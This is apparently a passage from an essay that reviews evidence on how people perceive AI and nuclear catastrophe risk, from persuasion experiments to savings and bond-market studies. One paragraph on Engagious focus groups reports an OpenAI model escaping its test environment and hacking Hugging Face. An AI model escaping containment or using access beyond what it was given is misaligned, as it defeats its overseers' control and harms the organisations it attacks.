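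Having people imagine a risk in their own lives may be a better way to make it feel close. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had people write about their own lives with help from an AI system that knew their circumstances. In one experiment, 1,007 people took part, and participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In another, with 894 people, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. Participants felt closer to the risk than people who read an expert's story on the same subject, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in the two experiments. Support for policies on satellite security rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16.

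People can therefore come to feel that a risk is much closer without much change in what they want the government to do. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites, a less divisive subject. The science funding experiment had its largest effects among people who knew little about the subject. Neither experiment was about dangers from AI. An AI catastrophe is unfamiliar and, since September 2026, divisive, so it is hard to predict which of the two results an experiment about it would resemble.

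Distance could also explain weak feeling about nuclear war, which Americans in the early 1980s described in mostly abstract terms. But it could explain a difference in how people feel about the two technologies only if one catastrophe seemed further away than the other. Some evidence suggests that AI catastrophe seemed further away in 2023, when people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction often said that AI was not a threat yet.

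### An audience that already agreed

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered matching surveys before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports their answers.

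The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. Kestin and Soares compare two explanations of this split. One is that each change was equally likely to go either way, and the other is that the true chance of going up was 29 in 35, the share they observed. The split is more probable on the second explanation by a factor of

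(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the ratio, but politeness towards the speaker could have produced it even if the arguments persuaded no one.

Before the event, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement could rise by at most seven percentage points. It rose by three. The 73% who had already chosen "strongly agree" could not give a higher answer afterward.

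The more serious limit is that the result describes only people who chose to attend. In a 2024 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement, so people who thought the argument wrong or silly had probably stayed at home. Among the 15 attendees who said they had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. But these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and a random sample might have included many who would have rejected the argument.

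The wording also raised the estimates, because it told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Suppose someone thinks this assumption has a 40% chance of being true, and gives catastrophe a 70% chance if it is and a 5% chance if it isn't. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 5% = 31%, but the survey would record 70%.

People change their answers even when they have learned nothing relevant, so experiments like these benefit from a control group. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll by the research group AI Impacts, asked Americans to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, showed them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One argument was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to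 music production. It had much the same effect as the others, and people rated it the third most compelling.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising participants' estimates. A reader suggested this was because it included a 5% chance of extinction, which was lower than many participants' initial estimates (the median was 11%).

None of the ten self-described experts at Harvard raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to establish much, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar result. In that study, people with machine-learning training or experience read a short text about AI risk, and their beliefs did not change significantly. Both groups may have already heard the arguments and so had less to learn from them.

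Kestin and Soares asked people how confident they were in their estimates, and average confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. They did not ask how worried people were or whether people did anything afterwards.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

A message that changes opinions may not be the one that gets people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions among 14,779 British adults. Chatbots tried to persuade some of them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects that included nuclear disarmament. Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. After a conversation of about seven minutes, the people whom chatbots tried to persuade were more likely to sign than people whose chatbot had discussed something neutral,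 by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, though with so few data points a moderate correlation is still possible. Stronger evidence is that filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for gaining signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points.

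Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already had. The Harvard audience was poorly suited to testing whether a talk changes minds, but it would have suited a test of whether a talk leads to action. The finding also weakens the case against messages about extinction, because most Americans already agree that reducing the risk should be a priority, and a message that barely changes anyone's opinion might still get some of them to sign a petition.

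One strategy was to tell people about the difference their help could make. This is close to the sense of efficacy that distinguished antinuclear activists from other citizens. At least three of the other seven strategies did as well or better. But signing takes almost no effort, so people may sign without expecting it to matter much. Efficacy may be more important for actions that take months.

### Would the same explanations apply to nuclear war?

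Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people might not respond to warnings of extinction from AI. All three could also affect how people feel about nuclear war. A reason that weakens feelings about both dangers equally cannot explain why people would feel differently about them.

Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory in 1986. According to the theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by holding more tightly to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. In the standard experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about a neutral or merely unpleasant subject, and researchers then compare how hostile the two groups are to a critic of their country. The Many Labs 4 project repeated a well-known 1994 version in more than a dozen laboratories and could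 not reproduce the effect. Supporters of the theory disputed the analysis, but the theory is now a weak basis for advice to campaigners.

Even if the theory is right, it applies to nuclear war at least as well as to AI. Everyone knows that nuclear weapons kill, while many people doubt that AI could, so a nuclear warning should be a stronger reminder of death and provoke a stronger defence. The theory also fits the AI evidence poorly. Hoes and Gilardi's participants on average thought AI more dangerous after reading headlines about extinction, rather than rejecting them. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves point out that searches for "AI suicide" surged in August 2025 after reports of a teenager's death, which means that people looked for more information after being reminded of death.

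Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, but someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 and expects it to keep adding 1 a year will predict 11. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people who make this mistake will find it unrealistic that AI could soon help build its own successors and improve faster and faster.

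This bias could help explain why people respond differently to the two technologies, because nobody needs to project a growth curve to see that existing nuclear arsenals could destroy a country. But it explains disbelief better than it explains a gap between belief and feeling. Someone who thinks powerful AI is a century away will tell a pollster that the risk is low and feel little worry, so their belief and feeling match. Menon and Zhang's experiment is also some evidence against the bias as a main cause. They gave people a date, so nobody had to work out how fast AI was improving, and an earlier date still did not make people more worried. However, some readers may have ignored the 2026 date because it seemed absurd, and the bias could be why it seemed absurd to them.

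The third reason is the self-reference effect, which psychologists first established in research on memory. In a 1977 experiment, people remembered an adjective better if they had considered whether it described them than if they had considered its sound or meaning. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this to warnings about AI, but better memory for a word doesn't show that people would join a campaign. The *As-If Machine* experiments suggest that even a story about someone's own life can have only a small effect on their politics.

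Very few Americans have experienced a nuclear attack, which should also weaken their feelings about nuclear war. Reactions to *The Day After* gave little sign that wartime memories made up for this lack of experience. People have much more personal contact with AI in everyday life, but using a chatbot at work doesn't help them picture AI killing everyone.

An example of AI causing serious harm may matter more than a personal connection. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which the message-testing firm played scripts about AI risk to conservatives and liberals. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model escaping its test environment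 and hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

Precedent explains the reaction better than self-reference does, because the hack had happened to a software company and not to anyone in the room. Precedent is also a real difference between the technologies, since nuclear weapons have had one since 1945. But the groups were small, there was no control group, and the August script had changed in other ways, including an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. There was also little room for the new script to change views on policy, because the July participants had already supported all six safety measures that the firm proposed, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

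## Savings and interest rates as evidence of belief

Most of the experiments on messages about AI ended with a questionnaire, so they could not show whether anyone lived differently afterwards. Savings show what people do with their money. They are also a fairer test of belief than protest, because people who expect a catastrophe may have reason to save less for old age even if they have no hope of preventing it. Economists have looked for this effect in national accounts, household surveys and the bond market.

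### Why expecting a catastrophe is a reason to save less

People who save give up spending now in order to spend later, and they want something in return for waiting. The real interest rate is the yearly return on safe lending after inflation. In the simplest standard model, with no uncertainty about growth, it settles at

r = d + m + γg.

Here d is impatience, the extra weight people give to the present for its own sake, and m is the annual chance of a catastrophe that leaves the saver unable to spend the money. The annual growth rate of consumption is g, and γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Growth matters because someone who expects to be richer later has less reason to save now.

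Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use a version of this formula, with m included in d, to study what financial markets expect from AI. In an earlier blog post, Chow and colleagues illustrated the effect of m with an extreme case. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If she borrows $10 at no interest, she expects to repay $5 on average, because there may be nobody left to collect. Borrowing stays attractive to her until the interest rate reaches 100%, when she would owe $20 and expect to repay $10 on average.

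Applying the formula to more ordinary beliefs means converting a risk over many years into a risk per year. If m is constant, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − m)ⁿ. The people in Pittsburgh who gave nuclear war one chance in three within their lifetimes had perhaps forty years in mind, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Those beliefs imply

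(1 − m)⁴⁰ = 2/3, so m ≈ 1.0% a year, and

(1 − m)¹⁰ = 9/10, so m ≈ 1.05% a year.

The two beliefs sound very different but should have almost the same effect on saving. If everyone held either one, interest rates would be about one percentage point higher. The prospect of nuclear war has its full effect only on savers who expect that they would die in one, as most Americans did by the early 1980s.

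One percentage point is a lot in the bond market, where the real interest rate on 30-year US government debt was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Its effect on a household depends on how willing the household is to move spending from one part of life to another. The economist Joel Slemrod did much of the research on saving and nuclear war. His 1982 paper, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, divides adult life into two periods of about thirty years, with a possible war between them. In his model, a household with the most flexible preferences he considered saves 29% of its first-period income if it thinks war is impossible and 17% if it gives war a one-in-three chance. With the least flexible preferences, the response is about a quarter as large.

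Chow and colleagues reviewed several studies suggesting that people save and invest less when they expect to die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people who had been too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them how long they were likely to live. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. All of these people had strong personal evidence about how long they would live, such as a diagnosis or a new medicine. The studies show that beliefs can change how much people save, but a number given to a pollster may not reflect that kind of belief.

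In one respect extinction should matter more than a person's own death, because it also leaves no children to inherit. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that people who acknowledge the risk of extinction also have less incentive to prevent it. But many frightening expectations are reasons to save more:

| What a saver expects | Likely effect on saving | Reason |
|---|---|---|
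| Human extinction | Less | Nobody will be left to spend the money |
| A disaster she may survive | Often more | She will need a reserve |
| Rapid growth that benefits everyone | Less | She will be richer anyway |
| Losing her job | More, if she can afford it | She will need a reserve |

A change in saving is therefore weak evidence of fear unless researchers also know what people were afraid of.

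### Nuclear fear and the saving rate

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has printed its Doomsday Clock since 1947. Its editors set the hands closer to midnight when they think nuclear war has become more likely. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) found that Americans saved less when the threat was greater, as judged by the clock and other measures.

In his 1982 paper, a forerunner of that article, Slemrod compared the clock with the share of income that American households and companies saved each year from 1948 to 1979, adjusting for income, wealth and unemployment. A move from twelve minutes to midnight, the clock's safest setting in those years, to two minutes, its most dangerous, was associated with a fall of about 1.7 percentage points in the saving rate. That is substantial relative to the average rate of 10.2%. The fall is within the range that his two-period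 example gives if the perceived chance of war varied by 5 to 20 percentage points.

But the clock moved only eight times in those 32 years, so almost anything else that changed slowly could explain the pattern. Slemrod tried adding the age of the population, taxes on capital and defence spending, and the result held in three of his four versions, but he did not consider the evidence decisive. The clock also records the opinion of a magazine's editors. Slemrod expected their opinion to move with the public's, but it often did not, so the clock was a poor measure of the fears savers may have been responding to. It stood at two minutes to midnight in August 1959, when few Americans told Gallup they expected a world war soon, and at a much safer seven minutes in September 1961, when most of them did.

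Slemrod's next study, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1988), used polls in which Gallup's affiliates had asked people in many countries to rate the chance of a world war within ten years from 0 to 10. For twenty rich countries, it compared the share of people who put the chance at 50% or more with the average private saving rate from 1981 to 1984. The United States had the highest share, 54.5%, and one of the lowest saving rates, 9.6%. After adjusting for income growth, the age of the population, public pensions and how many older men worked, Slemrod found that a country where the share was ten percentage points higher tended to have a saving rate 4.1 points lower. The version published under the same title (Slemrod, 1990) reports the same figure for nineteen countries.

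That estimate is too large to believe. It implies that if the fearful share of Americans had fallen to the Greek level of 18.2%, the American saving rate would have risen by about 15 points, to two and a half times its actual level. The estimate is also too large for Slemrod's own two-period example. In that example, if a tenth of the population went from seeing a one-in-five chance of war to a three-in-five chance, the national saving rate would fall by about 1.8 points even with the most flexible preferences, less than half of what he found.

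American saving in the 1980s also contradicts the cross-country estimate. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years, but by 1989 only 29% did. If the estimate were right, this drop would have raised the American saving rate by more than nine points, nearly doubling it. Saving instead declined over the decade. Other causes could have hidden a small increase, but are unlikely to have hidden one that large.

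Twenty countries are very few for a comparison that adjusts for five other influences. Slemrod gave larger countries more weight, and when he weighted all countries equally, the estimate fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. The finding held when he left out the United States. Countries differ in many ways that affect saving, such as how easily people can borrow and how much governments provide in old age. "World war" may also not mean quite the same thing in every language.

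Surveys of individuals avoid some of these problems because they compare people who live under the same government and tax system. Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990; Chow and colleagues give the sample as 431 Americans. People who reported more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They had also changed their saving in a less favourable direction, and they planned to save less relative to their current saving. These relationships remained after Russett and Slemrod adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

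This is the best of the nuclear studies because it measures fear and saving in the same people, but it cannot show that one caused the other. A generally pessimistic person may both expect a war and see little point in planning, and a few telephone questions will not fully measure that pessimism. Losing money may also make someone more pessimistic about everything, including world peace. The savings figures were also self-reported. A better study would follow the same people for several years and check whether those who became less afraid began to save more.

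In a 1985 paper that Slemrod summarises, political scientist Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey found no consistent relationship between fear of war and saving across several advanced countries. In data on individual Americans, the more fearful saved less, but only among people who saved something. Chow and colleagues wrote in their blog post that the nuclear studies had "severe limitations" for their purposes, although the studies would support their theory.

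A modest effect on saving would be consistent with Susan Fiske's conclusion that most people did nothing about nuclear war, because she mainly counted letters, donations and petitions. Saving less takes no effort, and people can do it without believing it will prevent a war. It doesn't require much worry either, since a person can decide once how much to pay into a pension and then stop thinking about it. People like the "hedonists" in Scott Hamilton's surveys could have saved a little less without appearing in a study of activism.

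If some of the calm citizens did save less for this reason, they believed what they told pollsters and acted on it privately. The surveys of individuals give some reason to think that some did, but they don't show how many or how much less they saved. The much larger effects in the international comparison are probably mostly due to other differences between countries.

### What interest rates reveal about AI

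No comparable set of household studies exists for AI, so economists have looked at the bond market. A bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until it pays out. When people want to save less, borrowers have to offer them a higher return, so yields should rise.

Chow and colleagues argued that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, should raise real interest rates whether it goes well or badly. It would raise m if it killed everyone and g if it made everyone rich. With γ = 1 and d = 1%, for example, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise r from 3% to 31%.

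In their blog post, Chow and colleagues used a forecast of about a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043 and assumed a 15% chance that it would then cause extinction. Their model predicted a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI soon, or the market was badly wrong.

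Even if interest rates had been high, they would hardly have shown whether investors were pessimistic or optimistic about AI, because people who expect extinction and people who expect extreme wealth both have little reason to save. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that AI would be deadly from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

Low rates do not show that people dismiss the risk, either. The college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, which is only about 0.03% a year. If every investor agreed with them, r would be only 0.03 percentage points higher, too little to notice among the other influences on interest rates. Hubinger's higher estimate would have a visible effect if the whole market shared it.

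### Why yields fell when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how US government bond yields change around the release of new AI models, when investors learn something new about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, all for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

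To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. When they measured changes from 15 trading days before each date to 15 days after, random dates rarely produced changes as large as the releases did. The result was statistically significant even after a correction for the number of bonds tested (p = 0.04), but not when they used 30 days either side (p = 0.13). They also divided the releases using predictions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Forecasters expected general AI sooner after 17 releases and later after 13, and the fall in yields was concentrated in the group of 17.

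In the theory that Chow and colleagues use, more fear of extinction raises yields, so if each new AI model had made investors more afraid, yields would have risen rather than fallen. Taken literally, the simplest version of the theory implies that the average release lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome (either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 percentage points, or lowered the consumption growth they expected by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

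But it would be just as wrong to conclude that investors have become less afraid. The fall in the annual chance of an extreme outcome per release, multiplied by 30 releases, comes to 2.9 percentage points. Investors would therefore have had to start with a probability of at least 2.9% a year, or about one in four per decade. It is hard to believe that bond investors thought extinction or boundless wealth that likely in late 2022, when few of them had used a chatbot and the 30-year real interest rate was well below 2.9%. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible.

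They also found more direct evidence that something besides beliefs about extinction was affecting bond prices. An ordinary government bond pays a fixed number of dollars, while an inflation-linked bond adjusts its payments for rising prices. Human extinction would make both worthless, so if investors had only changed their minds about extinction, the prices of both would have moved in the same proportion. Instead, the price of ordinary bonds rose relative to that of inflation-linked bonds for those with nine or more years to run, and the evidence was stronger for the longest ones. One possible reason is that investors expected less inflation in the long run.

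Yields could also fall for several other reasons even if investors take AI seriously. AI might increase total wealth but leave the people who hold safe bonds worse off, for instance by lowering their wages, so that they save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca that models this effect, with growth rising from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate falling to near zero. AI could also enrich people who are already wealthy and save much of what they gain. Or investors may think faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, although the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

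Models of AI and saving can also predict the opposite effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that the people who own the most when transformative AI arrives will control the largest share of it. This gives people a reason to build up wealth beforehand, and in the model interest rates rise. Because reasonable models predict effects in opposite directions, a change in yields alone is weak evidence of what investors expect.

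The finding also depends on which models a study includes. Nearly all of the models Andrews and Farboodi studied were closed, meaning that the company kept the trained model to itself. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) examined 47 releases, 23 of them open. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the open ones. When he combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero. The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, because in some of his tests it was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

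Yields rose around the releases of open models, but this is not clear evidence that investors fear extinction. Open models may alarm investors because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, but they may also spread the benefits of AI more widely or lead many companies to borrow money to build their own systems. Any of these could raise yields. Björkegren found no meaningful difference depending on whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their predicted dates for general AI earlier or later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result. The two samples differ, and with so few releases, other news may account for much of the pattern.

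### Whose beliefs are in a bond price?

Even a perfect reading of the bond market would show only what investors believe. Pension funds, banks, central banks and foreign governments hold a large share of US government debt, while many households own none directly. Prices also weight opinions roughly by wealth, whereas a poll weights them equally.

Professional investors may also not act on their own fears. A pension fund manager who privately expects AI to kill everyone still has to buy bonds to cover the pensions the fund has promised. A trader who bets that interest rates will rise benefits only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the profits, and so gets nothing if the catastrophe arrives without warning. Chow and colleagues acknowledged this problem but pointed out that borrowing to spend now would still make sense.

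Some readers of the post doubted that traders had considered the question. One commenter argued that market prices just add up what traders are thinking, and that hardly any of them had a probability for transformative AI in mind. Others found it hard to believe that so many people with money at stake would ignore such a well-known argument. By 2026 nearly everyone in finance must have heard the idea, but that doesn't mean they traded on it.

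### Job fears and household saving

Surveys of households come closer to measuring what the public believes. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*, a 2026 brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, a regional branch of the US central bank, examines how worries about AI affect people's plans to save. It uses a national survey of about 1,300 heads of household from December 2024 and another from December 2025, and covers only those who had jobs.

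The share of workers who worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10% in that year, according to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey*, which summarises the brief and a companion study. The share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21%. After adjustment for income, age and many other characteristics, workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save less.

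As in the nuclear result, fearful people saved less. But their fear was about unemployment, which in theory should lead people to save more, since they will need the money. Other research has found that it does. The University of Copenhagen's *Expecting to Lose Your Job Makes You Save More* (2025) describes a study in which people who thought they were at high risk of unemployment saved more and were more likely to take out unemployment insurance. *Threats of AI?*, by Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, found that workers in Luxembourg who saw AI and other new technology as a threat to their jobs put more into voluntary pension plans.

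The worried Americans may have had less to spare, as the Boston researchers suggest that some were already in financial difficulty or expected to be soon. Being unable to afford the same goods as the year before predicted lower expected saving more strongly than worry about AI did. The survey counted only money that people planned to "save rather than invest or spend", so a worker who moved money from a savings account into shares would have appeared to be saving less. If about 5% of one sample and 10% of the other were worried, the estimate is based on fewer than 200 worried people, who reported their plans rather than their actual savings.

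None of these surveys asked about extinction. People who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to save more, to cover the months without pay, while people who expect everyone to die have less reason to save. A single question about whether people "worry about AI" would combine the two groups, and their effects on saving could cancel out. No household study appears to link belief in extinction from AI to how much people save.

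The closest evidence is a few stories about insiders. Futurism's *AI Death Cult*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic, reports that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has stopped saving for retirement. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he said. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told The Atlantic that he expected humanity to be gone by the time he would retire.

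Soares's decision is good evidence that he means what he says, since it will cost him a lot if he is wrong. But it is almost no evidence of what the public believes, since he has spent years working on the danger and journalists seek out people like him because they are unusual. Not saving can be weak evidence even of what an individual believes. As the essay *You can't really bet on doom* points out, some people care much more about the present than the future or are just bad at saving. And if someone never had a pension, the fact that they don't pay into one is no evidence that they expect a catastrophe.

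Researchers could get better evidence by adding two questions to an existing household survey, asking how likely AI is to cause human extinction within ten years and within forty. They could ask separately about losing a job to AI and about nuclear war, and compare the answers with actual pension contributions, ideally for the same people over several years. Asking about timing would help separate belief in extinction from general pessimism. A 30-year-old who expects extinction in the 2050s has a strong reason to cut her pension contributions, but a 60-year-old who expects the same has very little, because most of her retirement would come first. If general pessimism were the cause, both would save less.
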